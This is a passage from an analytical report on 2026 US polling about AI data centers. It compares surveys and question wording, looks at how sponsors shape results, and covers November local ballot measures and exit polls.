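| Aged 50–64 | 53% | 53% | 37% | 16 |
| Aged 65 and over | 73% | 65% | 43% | 22 |
| Men | 47% | 51% | 33% | 18 |
| Women | 65% | 62% | 43% | 19 |
| Republicans | 52% | 49% | 29% | 20 |
| Democrats | 61% | 63% | 44% | 19 |

The drop hardly varies with how worried voters are about AI. It was 22 points among both the oldest voters and the youngest, who were much less worried. The youngest also cared much less about regulating AI. Among voters under 35, 46% supported a bill requiring safety tests for the most powerful systems, compared with 83% of those 65 and over.

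The age groups had only 200 to 300 people each, so the difference between two drops has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. Group comparisons also can't show which individuals changed their answers, and within each group they may still have been the voters most afraid of AI. The table is weak evidence, and it doesn't support the idea that guardrails won people over by calming fears about AI. People may prefer a regulated version of anything to an unregulated one.

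The age pattern also looks unusual compared with other polls. In Annenberg's summer survey, adults under 30 were the most opposed to a local data center and people 65 and over were among the least opposed. In this poll, the oldest voters were the most likely to refuse one. The wording may explain this, because the first question stressed the absence of AI rules, and older people are especially likely to want such rules. Careless answers may also have contributed. Asked to choose between a data center with guardrails and one without, 16% of voters under 35 chose the one without, compared with 3% of voters 65 and over. The institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks, but such checks don't catch every careless respondent.

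### Clean power, lower bills and cash

The institute's conclusion depends on comparing an attractive version of a data center with an unattractive one. Other pollsters have made similar comparisons using conditions unrelated to AI rules.

In its April survey for Climate Power, Global Strategy Group asked respondents about a data center in their community powered by various sources of electricity. Net support was +39 points if new wind and solar power supplied it instead of fossil fuels, −21 if new coal plants did, and −18 if it had diesel or natural gas generators next to it. The table compares these results with the institute's, counting "allow" as support and "do not allow" as opposition.

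| Less attractive version | Net support | More attractive version | Net support | Difference |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| No AI-specific rules (AI Policy Institute) | −36 | AI guardrails | +9 | 45 |
| New coal plants (Global Strategy Group) | −21 | New wind and solar | +39 | 60 |
| No power source given (Global Strategy Group) | −9 | Clean energy instead of fossil fuels | +31 | 40 |

The differences show that people respond to an attractive condition when a pollster offers one, not that opposition to data centers depends on AI rules, as the institute concludes. The same reasoning would imply that opposition depends even more on coal, but the two surveys used different questions and different respondents, so a gap of 60 points doesn't mean that power sources matter more than AI rules.

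The institute also didn't ask about a data center with no mention of AI rules, which would have shown whether guardrails attracted people or their explicit absence put people off. The Economist/YouGov poll from about ten days earlier, which didn't mention AI rules, allows a rough comparison. Among people who took a side, 71% opposed a data center in that poll, and 73% refused the one without AI rules in the institute's poll. The description of unregulated AI doesn't seem to have driven many people away, so the 19-point drop is probably close to the effect of adding guardrails to an ordinary data center.

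Rules on data centers themselves may make them acceptable to at least as many people as AI safety rules would. In Morning Consult's July poll of 2,202 registered voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), 42% wanted stronger local rules for data centers and 29% wanted limits on construction. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) adds the two figures to report that 71% want stronger rules or limits, but a voter who wants stronger rules may welcome a data center that a voter who wants limits would try to stop.

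Morning Consult also asked voters about a proposed data center that would have to disclose its electricity use, pay the full cost of the electrical infrastructure it needed and go through a public review. 58% would let the project go ahead and 24% would stop it. None of these conditions concerns how companies develop or use AI, yet net support was +34, much higher than the +9 for a data center with AI guardrails.

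Part of that advantage probably comes from location. Morning Consult asked about "a proposed data center", while the AI Policy Institute asked about one in the respondent's community. In Global Strategy Group's survey, moving a data center from somewhere in the United States to the respondent's community lowered net support by 18 points. Adjusting by 18 points would leave the building rules slightly ahead of the AI rules, but the two surveys are too different for such a small margin to mean much.

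*Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026), an October article on the news site Semafor, reported that AI companies could soften support for statewide moratoriums by committing to pay for related electricity costs and reduce local environmental harm. The "guardrails" in this headline are therefore mostly protections for residents, while the AI Policy Institute uses the word for rules on AI models and Americans for Responsible Innovation uses it for rules on construction. A reader who saw only the three headlines could easily think the polls had confirmed each other.

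Cash is the condition least related to AI safety. In its June survey of more than 3,200 adults, the University of Virginia asked the 2,642 who did not support a local data center to imagine a tech company negotiating a deal to give every resident a one-time tax rebate, then asked what rebate would make them "willing to say" that they supported the project. The median was $10,000. It rose with income, from $10,000 in households earning under $75,000 a year to $50,000 in those earning over $150,000. Another 22% of non-supporters would accept only a payment above $1 million, which is close to refusing any amount.

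About 18% of the adults surveyed already supported a local data center. If half of the others would support one for $10,000 or less, support would reach almost 60% without any rule on AI, compared with the 47% who accepted a data center with guardrails. But paying every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million by the university's estimate, and half of those who didn't already support a data center would still want more money.

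About a fifth of the non-supporters had no opinion and may have been easier to win over, so the $10,000 doesn't show exactly what opponents would want. The answers also weren't binding. Some people may have asked for more than they would accept, as they would in a real negotiation, and others may have agreed to "say" that they support a project they would still dislike. But the answers are hard to reconcile with the view that opponents mainly want AI regulated, or with the university's own conclusion that people who judge a data center are really judging the AI industry.

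### Separating the conditions

People who read about one feature of a data center often make assumptions about its other features. In Global Strategy Group's survey, 39% of voters expected a local data center to have a positive effect or no effect on their cost of living, rising to 52% if it would run on clean energy. For utility bills, the share rose from 35% to 53%. Some voters may have reasoned that wind and solar power are cheap, but others may have pictured a more responsible company. Voters who read about AI guardrails could likewise have pictured a company that the government watches closely in every respect, including its water use and electricity bill.

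An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose support for a data center depends on two conditions as follows.

| Invented example, % who support a local data center | Residents pay for grid upgrades | Company pays |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI rules | 22 | 46 |
| AI rules | 32 | 56 |

AI rules add 10 points in either column, and having the company pay adds 24 in either row. Suppose a pollster mentions only the AI rules, and everyone assumes that residents will pay if there are no rules, but half assume that the company will pay if there are. Support with the rules would then be halfway between 32% and 56%, or 44%. The rules would appear to add 22 points, more than twice their real effect.

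A conjoint experiment, like the German one on data centers, avoids much of this problem because respondents read several randomly varied features at once. One respondent might read about a data center that has AI rules and that residents pay for, and another about one that has no AI rules and that the company pays for. Because the features vary independently, data centers with and without AI rules are alike on average in every other stated feature. The researcher can then estimate the effect of AI rules by subtracting average support for data centers without them from average support for those with them, and do the same for each other feature.

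In *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, Jonas Heering and Erik Voeten describe the German experiment, whose features included the operator's nationality, the energy source, water use and the effect on local electricity prices. According to Heering (2025), nationality had the largest effect on support for a data center in the respondent's community, although electricity prices and water use also mattered a lot. Supporters of different parties had similar preferences except on energy. Voters for the Greens and the Left strongly preferred renewable power to coal and gas, while voters for the far-right AfD did not care which a data center used.

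In a separate experiment, Heering and Voeten prompted some respondents to think about digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own technology, before asking whether Germany should build more data centers. The prompt raised support only slightly, even though people cared a great deal about who would run a data center, which is a question of digital sovereignty. Americans could similarly care a great deal about AI, even though mentioning it barely changed their answers about local data centers in Change Research's test.

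A conjoint experiment measures only which data centers people prefer, so someone who opposes all of them can still strongly prefer a German operator to a Chinese one. It also can't measure the effect of a feature it leaves out, and the features Heering and Voeten describe don't include AI safety rules. An American version could include safety tests for AI models alongside grid payments, water limits and clean power. If safety tests raised support as much as the other features did, the AI Policy Institute's conclusion would be much stronger.

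The closest American evidence comes from Public First, whose respondents focused on resources and costs when they had to choose between considerations. The University of Virginia also ran a four-condition randomized experiment on which kinds of company investment people would prefer, recording opinions before and after the offer. Recording opinions beforehand would also have helped the AI Policy Institute's poll by providing a baseline that didn't mention AI rules.

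### How sponsors influence the result

Surveys that test what would make data centers acceptable tend to find support for whatever their sponsors work on. The AI Policy Institute found that AI safety rules make data centers more acceptable. Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, twice found that clean energy does. Its February survey, conducted by Blue Rose Research, reports net support of +25 for data centers powered by clean energy. Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports a net shift of +31 after voters learned that modern data centers recycle water, but that figure reflects whether voters said they had become more supportive, not a measured rise in support.

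These results may all be correct. The sponsors mainly influence which condition is tested. The AI Policy Institute did not compare its guardrails with lower bills, and Global Strategy Group did not compare clean energy with AI rules, so neither could have found that another condition mattered more.

Sponsors also choose how to describe a condition. *The AI Safety Majority* says the survey paired most policy options with the strongest objection to them, but the data center questions listed five possible benefits of the guardrails and no drawbacks. An earlier question about formal safety reviews included opponents' warnings about red tape and slower innovation, and 65% supported the reviews, compared with the 78% who preferred guardrails to no regulation. The warnings may not explain the gap, because the proposals differ, but a similar warning might well have lowered the 47%.

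Earlier questions in the poll may also have affected the answers. Before the questions on data centers, respondents answered 22 questions about AI policy and AI's risks, several of which mentioned bioweapons or cyberattacks. One asked whether they agreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI and that Congress should address it. Eighty-four percent agreed, though people who wanted Congress to act but doubted that the risk was serious could not answer accurately. These questions probably made respondents think about AI rules more than they would at a county hearing on a data center.

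The institute wrote the questions itself. In 2023 it had YouGov repeat some of its earlier questions word for word, and the results were similar. That is reassuring about the panel, but any problem with the wording would have affected both surveys.

Loaded wording doesn't always make much difference. Morning Consult asked voters how concerned they were that companies negotiate data center agreements without public input, "sidelining voters who deserve a say", and 77% were concerned. When it asked the same voters about agreements negotiated "without sufficient public input", leaving out the phrase about voters, 75% were concerned. They may have wanted to be consistent, but the extra phrase can't have added much. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, changing the alternative to a ban on local data centers moved support for the ban by 19 points, even though the wording of the ban stayed the same.

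## The CNBC survey of October 2026: pausing AI and refusing a data center

In October 2026, CNBC reported a survey that asked voters about pausing AI development and about having a data center nearby. A pause is a much stronger demand than regulation, so it is a better test of whether people oppose data centers because they want to stop AI. Among supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement, more opposed a data center than supported a pause, so some of those who opposed a data center must not have supported a pause.

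### Opposing a data center without favoring a pause

Political Wire quotes CNBC's results for an AI data center within 10 miles of the respondent's home. The last column is the remainder.

| CNBC, October 2026 | Oppose | Support | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All voters | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Democrats | 80% | 4% | 16% |
| MAGA supporters | 40% | 29% | 31% |

Among all Republicans and Republican leaners, 24% were in support. If MAGA supporters made up 50% to 70% of that group, support among the rest was 12% to 19%. The quoted figures don't include opposition among Republicans as a whole, but the totals give a rough idea. If Democrats were 35% to 45% of the voters surveyed, about half of everyone else was opposed.

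Political Wire quotes the survey's results on pausing AI only for MAGA supporters. Nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, 27% favored a pause, and about 18% chose neither.

Among MAGA supporters, 40% opposed a data center and 27% favored a pause, so at least 13%, or about a third of the opponents, opposed the data center without favoring the pause. If CNBC reached 250 MAGA supporters, the margin of error on that 13-point gap would be at most about 10 points, so the gap is probably real but could be much smaller.

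The two percentages still don't show whether MAGA supporters who opposed a data center were more likely than other MAGA supporters to favor a pause. The table gives the possibilities, including a link as strong as the one between views of data centers and views of AI's pace in Marquette's Wisconsin poll (a phi of 0.33).

| If the link among MAGA supporters is | Oppose a data center and favor a pause | Favor a pause, among opponents | Among everyone else |
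|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As negative as possible | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| Absent | 11% | 27% | 27% |
| As strong as in Wisconsin | 18% | 45% | 15% |
| As positive as possible | 27% | 68% | 0% |

In the third row, opponents are three times as likely as other MAGA supporters to favor a pause, but most opponents don't favor one. Someone could use this result to argue either that distrust of AI drives the opposition or that most opponents don't want to stop AI.

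CNBC asked the same people both questions, so it could use a crosstab to find which row is closest. The results that Political Wire quotes divide voters by party and by support for MAGA, not by their answers to other questions. They don't prove that any opponent wanted AI development to continue, because the 13% could all be among the people who chose neither answer, though that would be a strange coincidence.

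In CNBC's survey, 63% of voters, including 80% of Democrats, opposed a nearby data center. Support for pausing AI is probably far lower, since only 21% of likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI over guardrails. If support for a pause was similar in CNBC's survey, at least two-thirds of the voters who opposed a data center did not favor a pause.

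CNBC's question about data centers also produced unusually strong opposition. Among voters who took a side, 83% were opposed, compared with 71% or 72% in the spring polls by Gallup, Change Research and The Economist/YouGov. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* compares three pollsters' questions and finds less support for a data center "within 10 miles of your home" than for one in the respondent's community or area. Distance alone can't explain the difference, because POLITICO found less opposition in October (50%) when it asked about a data center within three miles of the respondent's home. Mentioning the home may matter more than the number of miles, but POLITICO mentioned it too, so some of the difference must come from other features of the polls.

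### Support for regulation among people who reject a pause

CNBC's option of continued development "while Congress works on regulations" suits voters who want strict rules, but voters who want no new rules would also naturally choose it, because the only alternative is a pause. The 55% who chose it therefore include people who disagree about whether AI needs regulating, and the 27% who favored a pause are a poor measure of how many MAGA supporters want regulation.

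A poll that ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos ran the same month helps to estimate the difference. Its sample was 2,545 adults from a probability panel, who answered between October 9 and 13, and its margin of error was 2 points (Ipsos, 2026). According to an ABC News article republished by WOND Radio (2026), 54% of Republicans said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

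MAGA supporters made up about 6 in 10 of the Republicans in that poll. If the other Republicans answered like independents, of whom 66% wanted more regulation, the share among MAGA Republicans was

(54% − 0.4 × 66%) / 0.6 ≈ 46%

The figure must have been at least 23%, even if all other Republicans wanted more regulation. If 46% is about right and the MAGA supporters CNBC surveyed held similar views, at least 19% of them wanted more regulation without favoring a pause.

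At least a fifth of Republicans approved of how Trump has handled AI and still thought the government should do more to regulate it, so dislike of his record can't explain all of the Republican support for more regulation. About 68% of Republicans approved of his record, including 80% of MAGA Republicans and 49% of other Republicans. Among Democrats, 92% disapproved of his record and 80% wanted more regulation, so some who disapproved did not call for more.

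Because CNBC's question gives Congress a role, the answers may also reflect distrust of Congress. In the Ipsos poll, 49% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26% trusted the Democrats more and 19% the Republicans. "Neither" was a more common answer for AI than for any of the other 12 issues, including corruption in government. A voter who would accept continued development under strict rules might choose a pause because they don't expect Congress to write them.

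A question with three answers would avoid some of this confusion. It could offer a pause, continued development under new federal rules, and continued development without them. Comparing the answers of people who oppose a data center with those of other respondents would then show separately whether opponents are more likely to want AI paused and whether they are more likely to want it regulated.

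### People who like AI but don't want a data center

The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll covered AI's effect on society, AI regulation and data centers. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives the answers on society by party, and WOND Radio's copy gives those on regulation and data centers.

| October 2026 | AI is bad for society | Government not doing enough to regulate AI | Oppose a data center in their community |
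|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All adults | 57% | about 67% | 72% |
| Democrats | 63% | 80% | 81% |
| Independents | 58% | 66% | 76% |
| Republicans | 47% | 54% | 58% |

Democrats were the most likely to give each answer and Republicans the least likely. The parties were further apart on regulation (26 points) and data centers (23 points) than on whether AI is bad for society (16 points). Because the gap on data centers is wider than the gap on AI, something besides opinions of AI must also divide the parties on data centers, such as views of the environment, or of Trump, who has strongly supported data centers.

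The share who want more regulation is close to the 68% that the Annenberg Public Policy Center found in the summer. The figures for opposition to a local data center, 61% in Annenberg's poll and 72% in CNBC's, are harder to compare because Annenberg offered a neutral answer and few people in the CNBC poll seem to have avoided taking a side.

The survey's results imply that at least 39% of adults both oppose a local data center and want more AI regulation. The minimum is 61% among Democrats, 42% among independents and 12% among Republicans. The overall share would be about 48% if the two views were unrelated.

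At least a third of adults who thought AI was good for society opposed a data center in their community. Forty-two percent of all adults thought AI was good for society and 72% opposed a local data center, so at least 14% held both views. Among Republicans, the figures were 51% and 58%, so at least 9% held both. These people can't be opposing data centers because they think AI is bad for society overall, although they may still want it regulated or dislike the companies that make it.

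Several of the poll's questions went to only half of the sample. If the questions on regulation and on data centers went to different halves, their answers can't be cross-tabulated. The minimums above would still hold, with a slightly larger margin of error, because each half represents the same public.

Adults were also much less likely to see a high risk that AI's growth would lead to human extinction than to oppose a local data center. A third saw a high risk of extinction. The share was 40% among Democrats, 34% among independents and 24% among Republicans. At least 39% of adults must therefore oppose a local data center without seeing a high risk of extinction. Far more people saw a high risk of more familiar dangers, including 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% for AI eliminating many jobs. Someone with those worries might want security rules or help for workers but see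 no reason for a pause.

Opposition to data centers depended only modestly on where they would be built. Sixty-six percent of adults opposed building new data centers in the United States and 30% supported it, while 72% opposed one in their community. If nearly everyone who opposed data centers nationally also opposed one locally, about nine in ten local opponents opposed them nationally too. In April, Global Strategy Group had found more voters in favor of building data centers in the United States than against it. NIMBYism can't explain opposition to data centers in other people's towns, but distrust of AI can, and so can the belief that data centers raise electricity prices or harm the environment wherever they are.

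MAGA Republicans were the most supportive group, with 53% in favor of building more data centers nationally. In CNBC's survey, only 29% of MAGA supporters would accept one within 10 miles. Part of the difference arises because many of CNBC's respondents took neither side. Among MAGA supporters who took a side, 42% were in support. Distance probably explains much of the remaining gap.

MAGA supporters had heard the same message from Trump on AI and data centers. ABC News reports that he called warnings about AI a "hoax" and met technology executives at the White House in September, saying afterward that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Yet his supporters seem to have followed him less closely on data centers than on AI. 80% of MAGA Republicans approved of his handling of AI, but only 53% supported more data centers nationally, so at least 27% approved of the first without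 supporting the second. Loyalty to Trump may make his supporters reluctant to ask for a pause, even if they are uneasy about AI. In that case, the share who favored a pause in CNBC's survey would understate how many of them have doubts about AI.

### Navigator: mixed views of AI and growing opposition

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found in September 2026 that data centers were more unpopular than AI. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 42% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 51% unfavorably. Fifty-eight percent viewed data centers unfavorably, and the same share opposed one in their local community.

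Sixty-three percent of Democrats opposed a local data center, as did 56% of independents and 53% of Republicans. Boudreau reports views of AI itself by 2024 vote. Half of Trump voters viewed AI favorably and 44% unfavorably, while Harris voters viewed it unfavorably by 59% to 39%. Republicans, like the MAGA supporters in CNBC's survey, were more willing to approve of AI than to live near a data center. Among all Americans, 55% used AI at least once a week, so at least 13% both did so and opposed a local data center.

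Most people also wanted data center construction slowed or halted. This majority combines people who would accept some construction with people who want none. People could want slower construction because the local grid can't keep up, and the most common concern about data centers was higher energy use and utility costs, which 44% named. Water came second at 38%, while 24% named secrecy and residents' lack of say.

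Navigator had asked some of the same questions in December 2025.

| Navigator | December 2025 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| View AI unfavorably | 41% | 51% | +10 |
| Oppose a local data center | 32% | 58% | +26 |
| Strongly oppose one | 17% | 36% | +19 |
| Say data centers are bad for the country | 18% | 41% | +23 |
| Say they are bad for the communities around them | 25% | 44% | +19 |

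Unlike Annenberg, Navigator found that opinion of AI had become clearly more negative while opposition to data centers grew. Both results may be right. Navigator's first survey came about two months before Annenberg's and its second about two months after, so AI could have lost support before Annenberg started or after it finished. The questions also differ. Annenberg asked what impact people expected AI to have on the country, and a person can come to dislike AI without changing that expectation.

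Still, the change in opinion of AI is too small to explain most of the rise in opposition to data centers. Even if everyone behind the 10-point rise in unfavorable views of AI had also begun to oppose a local data center, they would account for less than two-fifths of the 26-point rise in opposition. The rest would have to come from people whose overall opinion of AI had not turned unfavorable.

Support for regulation was already widespread before most of this happened. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reported significant support for more AI regulation in December, at similar levels in each party, when less than a third of people opposed a local data center. Many Americans must therefore have wanted AI regulated before they objected to a data center, if they ever did. It also found that the most popular approach to building data centers was to protect consumers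 from high costs and environmental damage, which is a demand about construction, not AI.

Differences between groups in the September survey mostly suggest that negative views of AI and of data centers go together. Rural Americans viewed AI unfavorably by 55% to 37% and data centers by 62% to 24%, while urban Americans were about evenly divided on AI. Midwesterners viewed AI more negatively than people in any other region, and 62% of them opposed a local data center, 4 points above the national figure.

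Such comparisons need care, because two polls found opposite age patterns. In Navigator's survey, people aged 55 and over were more negative about AI than younger people, and 63% of them opposed a local data center, a larger share than among the public as a whole. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll a month later, young adults were more negative about both. Sixty-five percent of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and over, and 80% of adults under 30 opposed a local data center, compared with 69% of those 65 and over.

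Part of the reversal on AI may come from the wording. Young adults use AI the most, and someone who finds it useful might rate it favorably and still think it is bad for society. In the October poll, 50% of adults said AI was good for them personally and 57% said it was bad for society, so at least 7% said both. The wording doesn't explain why the age pattern for data centers also reversed. If people who dislike AI tend to oppose data centers, older respondents who happened to be unusually skeptical would be more negative about both. But the same would be true if those respondents were gloomy about most things.

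## The November 2026 votes: local ballots, exit polls and a test of question wording

On November 3, 2026, people in ten states could vote directly on data centers. Lundry counted 47 measures on local ballots, and the side that wanted to restrict data centers won 46 of them, with a median of about 77% of the vote. These results help show whether people vote the way they answer polls about local data centers, but not whether the same people want AI regulated, because the measures concerned land, construction and tax breaks.

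### Who voted on the 47 measures

The median gives a village the same weight as a city. When all of the roughly 260,000 votes are combined, the restricting side's share is slightly lower, at 73%. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) cites a count of 40 of 41 from Ballotpedia, an election encyclopedia. Most of the difference from Lundry's count comes from Maine, where Bonatesta lists three moratoriums and Lundry lists seven.

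Voters sided against data centers on 46 of the 47 measures, whether that took a yes or a no vote. All 13 measures to allow or endorse a data center failed, and 33 of the 34 measures to restrict them passed.

However, the places that voted are not a representative sample of the country. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Local measures reach the ballot through residents' petitions or officials' decisions, and neither group has much reason to act unless a data center is planned or feared. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the tracker Lundry built, includes voter-approval rules "written to stop a data center". Many of these towns therefore already had organized opponents, and their voters had probably heard more about data centers than most Americans.

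Even so, opinion across Ohio was also lopsided. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. On election day, bans on data centers above a certain size or power capacity, many of them in Ohio, also averaged 71% support. The match is partly luck, because a lasting ban goes further than a temporary one and voters with no opinion can leave a ballot question blank.

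### A project in Wilmington and a procedure in Harwood

Support for restrictions varied with what the measure would do.

| Type of measure (Lundry) | Number | Average share for restricting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
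| Procedure, with no mention of data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, passed with 87%. It requires developers of very large data centers to give the community a financial guarantee if they want certain tax breaks. People could vote for that whether or not they would welcome a data center, just as they could support the "clear rules" in Morning Consult's July poll.

In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot, and about 80% of voters chose to overturn each one. The developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer, but the vote kept another developer from using the rezonings.

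Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, considered a proposal to require an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved. About 75% of the 430 voters, or some 320 people, rejected it, which was the only defeat for the side favoring restrictions.

Lundry's explanation is that voters reject a data center when they can picture it. Wilmington voters knew the site and what would be built there. With a rule like Harwood's, voters have to work out whether it would ever stop a data center, and it also applies to other industrial projects that some of them may want. Grove City, Ohio, passed a similarly broad rule with only 55% support. It requires a public vote on any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or needs more than half a million gallons of water a day.

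The averages are less reliable than they look in the table. Each town voted only on its own measure, so comparing types of measure also means comparing different towns. Four of the six votes on a specific project took place in Wilmington, so their 79% average comes from at most three places. Without Harwood, the average for procedures rises from 51% to 57%, which is still the lowest in the table.

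Lundry also thinks that the words "data center" mattered. The restricting side averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used them and 64% in the nine that didn't. But five of those nine were the procedural rules, which averaged 51%. The other four must therefore have averaged

(9 × 64% − 5 × 51%) / 4 ≈ 80%

which is higher than the average for measures that named data centers. These four may well be Wilmington's rezonings, where everyone knew what the land was for. Voters don't seem to need the words if they already know that a measure is about a data center.

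The votes on procedure differ most from what people tell pollsters. In August, Public First found overwhelming support for giving residents a binding vote on local data centers, but Grove City's voters only narrowly approved a rule giving them one. The comparison is imperfect because that rule covers all large developments, not just data centers.

### What voters told the exit polls

Surveys of midterm voters cover the whole country, so they avoid the problem of unusual towns. NBC's and CBS's exit polls both found 76% of voters opposed to a data center in their community. U.S. television networks have long shared the cost of exit polls, so the two figures may come from the same interviews and shouldn't count as independent results. The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). It found about three-quarters opposed, with majorities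 opposed in both Republican and Democratic states.

CBS also found majorities opposed in every party and in cities, suburbs and rural areas. The table compares CBS's party figures with those from the October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos and from an August survey of 1,000 adults by the University of Massachusetts. The university's researchers describe their survey in TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

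| Oppose a data center in their community | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| University of Massachusetts, August | 65% | 76% | 67% | 52% | 24 |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | 72% | 81% | 76% | 58% | 23 |
| CBS exit poll, November | 76% | 87% | 78% | 62% | 25 |

Part of the rise may come from polling voters rather than all adults, and from other differences in method. The gap between the parties hardly varies, which suggests it was wide but no longer growing quickly by the fall.

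A Rasmussen Reports poll from the same month found less opposition than CBS did. Of 1,045 likely voters surveyed from November 15 to 17, 57% opposed a data center in their community (38% strongly) and 35% supported one (16% strongly). Excluding those who didn't take a side, 62% were opposed. CBS found that same rate among Republicans, so a more Republican sample could explain all of the difference only if everyone in it were Republican. The pollsters' methods must account for some of it, although the published figures don't show how. Opposition in Rasmussen's polling had risen from 52% in July, the same direction as in the other polls, but with samples of about 1,000 each time, a 5-point rise is only slightly more than chance would be likely to produce.

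### Whether opposition changed votes for candidates

Many opponents of data centers might never choose a candidate because of the issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that opposition to data centers benefited Democratic candidates, because most opponents voted for them. It adds that most Republicans opposed a local data center but still mostly voted Republican.

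Most opponents of data centers would have voted Democratic even if the issue had changed nobody's vote, because Democrats were more likely to oppose data centers. Suppose the electorate was 35% Democratic, 30% independent and 35% Republican, and each group opposed data centers at the rate CBS found. Suppose also that 95% of Democrats, 55% of independents and 5% of Republicans voted for Democratic candidates, whatever they thought of data centers. Then 57% of opponents would have voted Democratic, compared with 35% of everyone else.

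The results for individual candidates are also hard to interpret, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, long held by Republicans. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown also won a Senate seat by about five points after running ads that called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". But Bonatesta reports that Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats by November 5. Their candidates for governor would have benefited from the party's strong year without mentioning data centers. In Texas, Greg Abbott had also called for tighter rules on data centers, months before he lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to halt new approvals.

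Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) mentions, by contrast, that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out on the issue. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to try such ads. In either case, the comparison doesn't show that the ads lost them votes. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a result from the polling firm Hart Research, which Climate Power had announced. Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground races. This doesn't show that the issue won them votes, because a voter can prefer a party's position on an issue and vote on something else. The people who told POLITICO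 in October that a candidate's opposition to data centers would make them more likely to vote for that candidate could also have voted on something else.

Pollsters can also ask voters directly, and two surveys found similar shares who considered the issue "crucial". In NBC's exit poll, 23% said that AI and data centers were a crucial factor when they chose a candidate for Congress. In the AP Voter Poll, about one in four called AI data centers "crucial". Lundry contrasts the AP figure with 56% in NBC's poll, but the 56% also includes the 33% who chose "major".

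### TrueDot's experiment

Lundry describes a TrueDot.ai survey, paid for by OpenAI, that tested how much such answers depend on the question. TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters on October 29 and randomly split them in half. It asked the first half how much the candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some", almost the same as NBC's 56%.

Respondents in the second half first said whether those positions influenced their vote at all, and only those who said yes were then asked how much. Of everyone in that half, 33% reported an influence.

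The 24-point difference is far larger than the margin of error of about 4 points, so the form of the question must have caused nearly all of it. The effect may be even larger, because if the 33% includes people who went on to say the influence was small, fewer than 33% would have said "a lot" or "some". If asking a yes-or-no question first lowered NBC's figure in the same proportion, it would fall from 56% to about 32%.

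This doesn't prove that 33% is the true figure. Asking "how much" implies some influence, and people who want to seem thoughtful may give a little credit to any issue a pollster mentions. A yes-or-no question makes it easy to say no, and voters may do so if data centers were their fourth or fifth consideration. Neither version shows whether anyone actually changed their vote. But for about a quarter of voters, the answer seems to depend on how the pollster asks, which suggests that data centers were not decisive for many of them.

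TrueDot also asked for the single most important issue, and 3% named data centers, which ranked 14th out of 15. Reason reports that an NBC poll in October also found 3%. This question errs in the other direction, because an issue can matter to most voters and still come first for very few. Reason objects that hardly anyone would have named data centers in 2024, and that voters who put the cost of living first may have been thinking of data centers' effect on electricity prices. Some surely were, but the cost of living also includes rent and groceries, so the answer doesn't show how many had electricity in mind.

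OpenAI, which sponsored the poll, needs data centers and would benefit if politicians believed that opposing them wins few votes. Its sponsorship can't explain the gap between the two halves of the sample, because respondents were randomly assigned to one question or the other. But an opponent of data centers could have paid for a poll with only the direct question and announced that the issue influenced 57% of voters.

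### Bills, AI, and a question that joins two subjects

Lundry concludes that the midterms were an "affordability election" and not an AI election, and that data centers were the part of the affordability problem that people could see and, unlike grocery prices, vote against.

Voters in NBC's exit poll rated several issues well above AI and data centers. Government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90%, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74% and immigration enforcement for 73%. CBS News (2026) also reports that economic issues hurt the president's party. When TrueDot asked what Washington should make its priority in 2027, 38% chose the economy, 27% grocery costs and 10% data centers.

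The claim that opposition to data centers was about bills rather than AI is less certain. Lundry's main evidence for this is TrueDot's question on what worried voters most about data centers.

| Main worry about data centers (TrueDot) | Share of voters |
|---|---:|
| Higher electricity bills | 23% |
| AI harms | 15% |
| Strain on the electric grid | 15% |
| Water use | 13% |

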